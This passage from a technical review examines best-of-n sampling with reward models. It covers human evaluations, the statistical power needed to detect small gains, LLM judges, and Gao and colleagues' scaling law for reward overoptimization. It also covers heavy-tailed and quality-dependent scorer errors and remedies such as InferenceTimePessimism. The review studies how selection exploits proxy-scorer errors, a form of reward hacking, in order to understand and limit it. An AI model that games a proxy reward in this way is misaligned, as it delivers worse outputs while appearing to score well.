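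The weakest assumption is that the relationship is the same across the whole range of scores. A reward model that separates bad answers from decent ones but cannot rank the decent ones could also produce the 68%, but its gains would stop at larger n, whereas they would continue if the assumption held. The estimate also comes from a 2021 reward model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Some sampling, but not too much

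Nakano and colleagues also used their second reward model, which had predicted human preference well up to n = 64, to study whether a fixed amount of computation is better used on more samples or on a larger model. They concluded that it is generally efficient to use some best-of-n sampling, but not too much. The efficient combinations they chose were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion.

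On the reward model's scale, a win rate of 68% corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. If the gain follows m(n), going from one sample to two adds about 0.18 of those points, and going from 32 to 64 adds about 0.09. Doubling the number of parameters in the model that writes the answers also added roughly 0.09 points, though Nakano and colleagues call that trend noisy. Either kind of doubling roughly doubles the cost of an answer. By this rough calculation, the first few extra samples are a better use of money than a larger model, but by n = 64 the two are about equally good.

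### Human evaluations since 2025

More recent studies usually test a single value of n. The cleanest of these, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of AI-generated prose. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts, and fine-tuned versions of the same models produced 20 edited versions of each. For each draft, three writers from a group of nine professionals ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest reward, without seeing the scores.

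The selected edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. A text with an average rank of 1.58 out of three wins roughly 71% of its comparisons with the other two. Comparing the selected edit with the random edit better isolates the effect of selection, because both were edited. It slightly understates that effect, because Chakrabarty and colleagues first discarded any edit that scored below the draft, so the random edit also benefited from some selection.

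The writers agreed with the reward model much more often when the gap in scores was larger. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less on the model's ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. As n grows, the best candidate and the runner-up tend to have closer scores, so readers have more trouble seeing each further improvement.

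Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, tested much larger values of n, up to 1,024. They used five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model to translate from English into Japanese and a small quality-estimation model to pick the translation. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages for each model size. The human reference translations averaged 73.5 out of 100.

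| Model size (parameters) | Single translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Annotators rated the best of n higher at every model size, but the gain was far smaller for the better models. A strong model's translations may differ less from one another, which leaves less to select from, or ratings may bunch together once a translation is about as good as the human one. The samples are small, and the 7-billion model's single translations scored slightly below the 3-billion model's, probably by chance. Annotators saw translations only for the smallest and largest n, so we can't tell from their ratings whether most of the gain came by n = 16.

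Word-overlap scores did not match the annotators' judgments, as had also happened for summaries in 2020. Averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, the scores peaked at around 16 to 32 samples and then declined slightly. A study that relied on them would have missed most of the improvement the annotators saw.

Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between people and the scorer in a study of advertising, *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*. They trained a model to predict whether a reader would click on an advertisement written into a chatbot's answer, and used it to pick the best of 15 answers. Five annotators saw 100 pairs of generated advertisements and chose the one in each pair that people would be more likely to click. The majority agreed with the scorer on 92% of the pairs. This measures agreement about pairs, not how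 often the best of 15 beats a single answer. If many pairs had widely separated scores, agreement would be high even if typical candidates were hard to tell apart.

Best-of-n can also yield small gains when the candidates are very similar, even if the scorer is accurate. In a separate example from the same study, the expected top score on a five-point scale rose only from 3.48 with one candidate to 3.70 with ten and 3.76 with thirty. Turner-Smith and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the candidates.

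*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on professional work, but together with other changes. Experts compared AI-made documents, spreadsheets and slides with work by human professionals. The researchers gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work carefully, let it fetch web pages, and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts. GPT-5's win rate against the professionals rose by 5 percentage points. The paper credits the prompt and gives no separate figure for best-of-4, so this result doesn't show how much the selection step helped.

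### How many judgments a small gain needs

The scarcity of human curves has a statistical cause. With J independent judgments, a measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5/√J. To have a 90% chance of detecting an advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the true win rate must lie about 3.24 standard errors from 50%. If δ is its distance from 50%, solving for J gives

J ≈ 2.63 / δ².

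In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) recommends this formula for planning evaluations. Because δ is squared, halving the advantage quadruples the number of judgments needed.

| True win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 68% | 81 |
| 58% | 411 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

Showing that best-of-64 beats a single answer therefore takes fairly few judgments, but showing that it beats best-of-16 takes many more. With the correlation of 0.28 from WebGPT, best-of-64 would win 54.6% of direct comparisons with best-of-16, and detecting this would take about 1,250 judgments. At ten minutes each, that is more than 200 hours of work. In GDPval, where a single comparison took experts over an hour, it would be more than 1,250 hours.

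These numbers are best cases, because Lee leaves out ties, which don't show which output is better. Few evaluations are large enough to detect such steps. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a relatively large one, with 800 comparisons and about 65 annotators. By Lee's formula, even an evaluation of that size can reliably detect only win rates of about 56% or more. With 100 comparisons, the win rate must be at least 66%.

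Small differences are common even between different models. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 judgments each on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. In 17.6% of the pairs, the win rate was within 10 points of 50%, and detecting the difference in these pairs typically took about 500 judgments. Lee also proves that distributing the judgments among prompts more cleverly cannot help much when the difference between the models is spread evenly across the prompts. An evaluation that finds no significant difference between two values of n may therefore have been too small.

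### AI judges in place of people

Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge. For the GDPval benchmark, Patwardhan and colleagues relied on human experts for their main results and offered an experimental automated grader as a substitute, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on improving the software that runs AI agents, uses the same benchmark but replaces the experts with a panel of three language models. Each model judges every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and the majority decides.

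Such judges can rank methods well and still get the size of a gain wrong. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early system that simulates human annotators with language models, ranked training methods almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But one model trained by reinforcement learning had a win rate of 55.1% with people and 46.8% with the simulated annotators. For ChatGPT, the figures were 52.9% and 61.4%. These errors of about 8 points are about as large as the advantage that reinforcement learning had in WebGPT.

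A language model can also do the selecting. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice.

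The 0.27 is close to the 0.28 implied by WebGPT's win rate, but this may be a coincidence. Landesberg's references are stored scores, with no new human votes, and the four responses came from several models and prompts. The result fits the normal model fairly well. Under that model, a correlation of 0.27 should give 27% of the possible improvement. The result could be lower because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied in two thirds of cases, and chance often decided the winner.

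Asking the judge, GPT-5, which of two responses was better worked much better than choosing by separate scores. On 7,000 pairs of responses, direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible gain, while separate scores achieved 21%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, and the advantage was less consistent in a stricter best-of-4 test. Still, by the correlation rule, tripling a scorer's share of the possible gain helps about as much as raising n from 4 to 1,000.

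## At what n does true reward start to fall?

In published experiments, the n at which true reward starts to fall ranges from 4 to somewhere beyond the largest n tested. It depends on the scorer, its training data and even the format of its input.

Because human ratings are expensive, most of the evidence comes from experiments that use a gold reward model instead. Gao and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2022, and later studies start from their formula for the curve.

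### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used the same setting as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The prompts are a broad mix of instructions. Their main reference policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned on answers written by people.

1. The gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the reference policy. It always preferred the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise.
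2. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller proxies, which did hardly better than chance.
3. They ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold reward of the selected response, using the subset method from the WebGPT paper.

Averaged over prompts, the gold reward of the selected response rose, levelled off and then fell. The gold reward changes much less regularly on single prompts. For the riddle about what is full of holes but holds water, the proxy selected "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold reward of 0.48. It selected an answer about a tornado at n = 100, with a gold reward of −0.34, and one about a pothole at n = 30,000, with 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct answer, a sponge, so the gold reward is also an imperfect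 measure of quality.

### The formula and its peak

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the reference policy and α and β are constants for a given proxy. Multiplied out, this is α√KL − β·KL. The first term is the familiar square-root growth. The second is a loss in proportion to the KL divergence, and so roughly in proportion to log n. Nothing in the paper derives this form. The researchers arrived at it by trying different formulas on their data, and Gao and colleagues wrote in a summary that they suspected a deeper theoretical reason.

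"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested its formula on new data. The formula was chosen from results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the rest of the curve well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because two adjustable constants can match many hump-shaped curves after the fact. But the test extended the range less than the sample counts suggest, because the formula depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 between 1,000 and 60,000 samples.

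The position of the peak follows from the slope of the curve, α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d = α/2β,

and putting this value back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

α²/2β − α²/4β = α²/4β.

(A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the position of the peak.)

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients and peaks but give no table of values, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of gold reward.

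| n | KL, in nats | Gain in gold reward | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 92% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 | 98% |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 93% |

Twelve samples bring three quarters of the peak gain. At a fraction f of the distance to the peak, measured in d, the curve reaches 1 − (1 − f)² of its maximum height, so it reaches 75% at the halfway point. The KL divergence there is a quarter of its value at the peak, or 1.56 nats, which takes 12 samples.

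The curve is very flat near its peak. Between 256 and about 10,000 samples, the gain stays within about 2% of its maximum, and in this example best-of-60,000 is still as good as best-of-78. The gain disappears completely only at d = α/β, or about 200 billion samples, so overshooting the peak wastes a great deal of computation long before it makes the output worse than a single sample.

### Why the turning point is hard to predict

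The number of samples at the peak is roughly e^(1 + (α/(2β))²), so small changes in the coefficients change it greatly. If β is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the peak moves from 1,400 samples to about 150. If β is 0.15, it moves to about 180,000. The height of the peak changes far less, to 1.00 in the first case and 1.67 in the second.

A different model of the problem has the same sensitivity. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* considers tasks with right and wrong answers and assumes that the scores of each kind follow a normal distribution. If right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but the scores of wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

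n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose the average scores of right and wrong answers are 1 point apart, and right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, n* is about 260. If theirs is 1.2, n* is about 270,000. No one could estimate the two standard deviations from a modest sample precisely enough to tell these cases apart with confidence. The formula also gives only the rough scale of the crossover, not the exact peak.

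A team therefore has to measure the n at which true reward peaks in its own setup. The formulas are more useful for showing which changes raise or lower that n.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward reaches a higher peak when the proxy is larger. Both α and β change smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and β gets smaller as the proxy grows. Because the trend is smooth, one can estimate the peak for a proxy of a new size before running the experiment.

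Training the proxy on more comparisons also helps, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and selecting with them brought almost no gold reward. Repeating the same data helped little. A proxy that guesses at random has a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, with the same number of training steps as the four passes, lowered it to 0.655.

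The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably doesn't apply to current models. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not need clearly fewer comparisons to start improving, and noted that some of their other internal results contradicted this. The experiments by Aouad and colleagues started at 600 comparisons, and their formula for the peak reward fitted closely without a threshold, so a flat stretch below 2,000 seems unlikely.

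Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data on α and β as neatly as that of proxy size. The theory by Aouad and colleagues fills part of this gap. Because best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, it reaches their limit of log(1 + 2pM) nats, for M comparisons and a share p of relevant responses, at

n ≈ e(1 + 2pM).

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this is about 5,400 samples. Doubling the data roughly doubles the number of samples worth drawing but raises the reward only slightly. The 5,400 figure is only a rough guide, because p is a simplified measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. True reward must stop rising at the bound, but it may not start to fall there.

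Making the reference policy larger hardly changes the n at which gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold reward and gained less from selection, much as the larger translation models gained less in human ratings. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and therefore at almost the same n, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly identical for the two policies. The result held with both a small and a large proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

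### Reinforcement learning peaks at a different KL divergence

The same team also trained policies against the proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold reward again rose and fell, but it followed another formula:

R = d(α − β log d).

This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula must be wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried either fit the data less well or extrapolated worse. α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, so only β had to vary with proxy size.

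Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward starts to fall at a higher divergence. Best-of-n always samples from the original policy, but each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy, so without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

A KL divergence that is safe for one method can therefore be past the peak for the other. According to OpenAI's explanatory post, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-60,000 has the same divergence but may not be safe, since true reward peaks at n = 1,400 in the example above.

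This is why Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. They told a reader that they had used it mostly because earlier work did. Proxy reward is a better common scale. The gold rewards of best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike, though not identical, when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward later peaks higher.

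The researchers also tried penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect was much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### How far the 2022 results reach

The formula comes from one set of prompts and one family of models, all from the GPT-3 era. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in the WebGPT setting but did not report fits. The 2020 human ratings of Reddit summaries also rose and then fell as n grew, so the general shape is not an artefact of using a model as the judge.

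Real human preference could peak at a different n than the gold reward does. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, and Gao and colleagues caution that reward models are substantially correlated with each other. If they make some of the same mistakes, a proxy will agree with the gold model where a person would disagree with both, and human preference would peak at a smaller n than the gold reward. The noise-free labels may also make the proxies look better than they would with labels from real annotators, who often contradict each other.

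The formula also predicts that gold reward falls without limit as n grows, which is impossible when the true reward has a lowest possible value, as accuracy does. So it is best read as a description of the curve around its peak.

### Replications with other models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Sampling and scoring up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. The largest n gave a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Proxy size and data had effects similar to those in the original experiment.

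With clean labels, however, Coste and colleagues found the fall difficult to observe within 12,500 samples. To make it easier to see, they flipped a quarter of the training labels, close to how often human annotators disagree. Noisy labels can evidently move the turning point from beyond an experiment's range to well inside it. Their replication supports the shape of the curve, but they did not fit the formula to their data.

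Other replications use training instead of best-of-n. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under reinforcement learning, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Its gold standard was GPT-4's judgments of Reddit summaries.

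Rafailov and colleagues tested the formulas and found that the one for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support using the square root of KL divergence as the horizontal axis, but don't show which of the two formulas is right. Both have a single hump and two adjustable constants, so telling them apart would take precise measurements far from the peak.

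*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) follows the same design with newer models. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to write stories, while other Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters chose the better of two drafts. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. In one run, the story-writing model's gold rating climbed to 803 on an Elo scale (a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess), then dropped to 501 by the end of training. Larger judges again gave better results, even when they were larger than the story-writing model. The study confirms the rise and fall in current models, but Raychev and colleagues call their curve fits descriptive, so the fits don't establish a law.

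Aouad and colleagues come closest to repeating the best-of-n experiment with larger models, but they fitted only how the height of the peak changes with the amount of data and did not re-estimate α and β. None of these studies fitted the best-of-n formula to new best-of-n data and then tested it at a larger n, as Gao and colleagues had done. Later studies support the finding that true reward rises and then falls, but the evidence for the exact quadratic formula still comes mainly from the original experiment.

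### Test accuracy is a poor guide to the turning point

A proxy's test loss may not predict how well it withstands selection. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies of the same size on identical data, changing only the random seed. Gold reward fell for some proxies with lower test losses but not for the one with the highest. This result counts against an earlier suggestion by Gao and colleagues, who found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss might withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and training data.

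Raychev and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. A developer relying on test accuracy alone would therefore have chosen the worse judge for training. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference.

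### Many curves have not turned down yet

In recent best-of-n experiments on tasks with checkable answers, falls in true reward are uncommon. Gui and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question included and once without it. When the question was included, no curve of true reward against n showed a statistically supported fall.

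Accuracy clearly fell in only one case, when a reward model called Tulu scored answers to the harder problem set without seeing the questions. It peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256, with a 95% interval from 3 to 9 points. When the same model could see the question, accuracy peaked at n = 64. When a placeholder replaced the question, it peaked at n = 96, with no significant fall afterwards. The answers were the same each time, so the format of the reward model's input alone moved the peak from n = 4 to n = 96.

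Gui and colleagues also analyzed public data with 65 combinations of task and reward model. True reward rarely fell, and only in code generation. But these data contain only 32 responses per prompt, and best-of-32 reaches just 2.5 nats. In the worked example that peaks at 1,400 samples, true reward would still be rising at n = 32.

An experiment that stops at small n can't rule out a later fall, because results at large n depend on outputs that are rarely selected at small n. Suppose a scorer is unreliable only among the top 0.1% of outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that at n = 32 this can change the average true reward by at most about 3% of its range. At n = 1,000, the same fault can affect most of the selected outputs. In one of their simulations, the gain was mathematically certain to disappear eventually, but it was still rising when the experiment ended at n = 512.

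They therefore advise against extending a rising curve beyond the number of samples drawn. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve has only one peak if outputs get better as the scorer ranks them higher, up to some rank, and worse beyond it. In that case, a developer with true rewards for a test batch can raise n within the sampled range until the estimated benefit of one more sample is no longer positive, without assuming a formula for the curve.

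## Why does true reward fall, and can the fall be prevented?

Ordinary random error in the proxy reward makes true reward grow more slowly than the proxy reward, but true reward still grows. True reward falls only when the outputs with the very highest proxy scores are worse than those just below them, which requires a particular kind of error.

### Ordinary noise and rare large errors

When the score is true quality plus independent normal noise, the correlation rule implies that a fixed share of any gain in score is real. If the noise has four times the variance of quality, that share is one fifth. At n = 1,000, the returned output's score is 7.2 standard deviations of quality above average, and its quality is 1.4 above average. At n = 60,000, its score is 9.5 above average and its quality is 1.9 above. Most of the apparent gain is noise, but extra samples do not lower expected quality.

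Now suppose the scorer also gives very long answers very high scores, because longer answers tended to be better in its training data. One answer in 1,000 is long and rambling and outscores every ordinary answer, although its quality is one standard deviation below average. For all other answers, noise and quality have equal variance. Best-of-n returns a rambling answer whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

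| n | Chance of a rambling answer | True gain, noise only | True gain, noise and rambling answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.66 | 1.49 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.21 |

The gain peaks at about 1.5 standard deviations near n = 100. By n = 4,000, the returned answer is nearly always rambling, and so worse than a single sample. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the fault, because about three quarters of random sets of 300 answers contain no rambling answers.

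*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives a real example of such an answer. A small Llama model had to find the difference between two people's loads of laundry. Its long step-by-step solution halved the wrong person's load and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model placed this answer in the top 0.2% of responses.

### Scoring errors with heavy tails

True reward can also fall when errors are independent of quality, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0 as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as normal distributions are.

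If an output's score is the sum of its quality and an error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 most likely comes from 5 of each. This even split is about 70 billion times as likely as average quality with an error of 10. If the density of the error instead falls only as the fourth power of its size, average quality with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as an even split, so the highest scores carry almost no information about quality.

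Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They consider accepting only outputs that score above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does at large n. If error and quality are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to that of a single sample as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality but has a tail lighter than any exponential, average quality instead grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

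Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty or cap on KL divergence, in the hope that a policy close to the reference policy can't exploit the scorer much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that a share 1/t³ of reference outputs scores above t, for every large t. A new policy could raise this share to 5/t and leave the outputs otherwise as they were. This raises the mean score by at least 5 points, however large t is. With t = 1,000, outputs above t make up 0.5% of the total, and the KL divergence is only about 0.07 nats. With t = 100,000, they make up 0.005%, and the divergence is about 0.001 nats. In both cases, nearly all outputs are only as good as before. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.07 nats could not raise the mean by as much as 0.4.

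Best-of-n can't produce such a policy at ordinary values of n. It makes no output more than n times as likely, whereas the policy with t = 1,000 makes some outputs 5 million times as likely. But a limit on KL divergence doesn't protect best-of-n from a fall in true reward either. Its divergence depends on n and not on the tails of the errors, so capping the divergence just caps n. A cap that is safe when errors are normal may allow n to go past the peak in true reward when they are heavy-tailed.

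The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seem to be light-tailed. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score extremely highly. If a policy returned the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time, its mean score would rise by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

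### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which is puzzling if errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect it fell because error and quality are not independent. In the example of the rambling answers, the large errors all belong to bad answers.

True reward can fall when the scorer's errors depend on quality, even if the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scorer errs only on outputs between 1 and 2 standard deviations below average, where its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.

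| Outputs scoring above | Share of all outputs | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.055% | −0.97 |

Truly excellent outputs become rare faster than poor outputs with lucky scores do, so the poor ones take over at the top. (Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in which the noisy outputs lie within one standard deviation of average, and state that the gain vanishes in the limit. By direct calculation, quality approaches one standard deviation above average in their example, so the gain is capped rather than lost.)

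### How much can best-of-n lose in theory?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a worst-case answer for a single prompt. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- True reward and proxy reward both lie between 0 and a known maximum R.
- The proxy's mean squared error, averaged over outputs of the reference policy, is ε².
- Success means average true reward, compared with that of a better target policy.
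- The target policy's outputs are not too rare under the reference policy. A number C, called coverage, measures how many times likelier the target policy makes its own outputs, on average.

Once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the target policy's. The second term is the possible loss from scoring errors.

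The square root comes from how strongly best-of-n favours the top ranks. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The square of this factor averages about n/2 over reference outputs, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the scoring error on returned outputs is at most about ε√(n/2). With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.5 at n = 200.

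Huang and colleagues also prove that losses of this order can occur. For example, suppose the scorer overrates a fraction 1/n of outputs by ε√n, enough to rank them above all others, and scores the rest exactly right. The mean squared error is then ε², and best-of-n returns an overrated output about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05, 1% of outputs are overrated by 0.5 when n = 100, and 0.25% are overrated by 1 when n = 400.

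The worst-case scorer is therefore different for each n. The √n describes the worst possible loss when only the scorer's average error is known, and the loss from any particular scorer need not follow it. In the rambling example, the harm levels off once nearly every batch contains a rambling answer.

Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n may lose an amount of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method loses an amount of order ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001. The gap disappears under the stricter assumption that no output is more than a moderate number of times as likely under the target policy as under the reference policy. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. For example, suppose a tenth of the reference policy's outputs are correct, and the target policy produces only those correct outputs, in the same relative proportions.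 Each correct output is then exactly ten times as likely under the target policy.

### An alternative that favours high scores less strongly

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which works in three steps.

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Give each output the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if this is negative. The developer sets β, and the program finds the λ that makes the weights average 1.
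3. Go through the outputs and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

The weight grows only in proportion to the score, and it can't exceed R/β however many outputs the program draws. Suppose the whole output distribution consists of the four invented answers from the first section, with proxy rewards of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6. With β = 0.4, λ is 0.43, and the method returns the four answers 0%, 4%, 23% and 73% of the time, for an average gold reward of 0.60. At large n, best-of-n would almost always return the last answer, which has a gold reward of 0.50.

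If β is suited to the error and the coverage, this method achieves the optimal order of loss for every sufficiently large N. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-8,192 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n made answers 5.6% less accurate than single samples, while the new method made them 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%.

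This comparison favours the new method because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192. It shows that the method prevents a large loss when n is far too high, but not that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Many of the differences were also not statistically significant.

### Does the verdict change with win rate?

Sriraman and Block accept these theorems but reject their measures of success and error. (Block is also an author of the earlier paper.) They prefer to measure success by win rate against the reference policy, because it depends only on comparisons. They object to mean squared error because doubling every score changes it but leaves the choices of best-of-n the same.

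They instead measure the scorer by its pairwise error δ, which is roughly the probability that the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two reference outputs is better, with a disagreement over a tie counting half. They then prove two main results about best-of-n.

- Its shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times n·δ·log(1/δ), plus a term that shrinks as n grows and depends on how far the target policy is from the reference policy.
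- No method can guarantee a smaller loss than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, apart from a logarithmic factor. This result assumes that no single output has a positive probability, so repeated outputs never occur.

The first term still grows with n, so overoptimization remains. In the rambling example, 0.2% of pairs include a rambling answer, so the fault adds at most 0.002 to the pairwise error, but at n = 1,000 it determines which answer is returned 63% of the time.

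The papers' measures therefore differ in whether the size of a failure matters. A rare output that the scorer hugely overrates can greatly lower average reward, but it can lose only one comparison under win rate, however bad it is. Win rate seems the better measure when readers simply prefer one story to another, and average reward seems better when some mistakes do far more harm than others. For right-or-wrong tasks, the two measures agree, and both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

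Sriraman and Block also offer a simpler remedy, which is to draw N outputs and return a random one from the top N/M instead of the best. With N = 6,400 and M = 64, this means a random pick from the top 100. Their bound contains M·δ instead of the n·δ in the bound for best-of-n, so drawing more outputs with M fixed no longer increases the risk.

In the rambling example with M = 64, the method returns a rambling answer 6.4% of the time at any large N, and the true gain is about 1.6 standard deviations, slightly above the peak of best-of-n. With M = 1,000, nearly all the answers in the top fraction are rambling, and the result is as bad as best-of-4,000. The method prevents the decline as N grows, but the developer must choose M, which is no easier than choosing n. It also gains little from further sampling, since raising N beyond a few multiples of M barely improves the bound.

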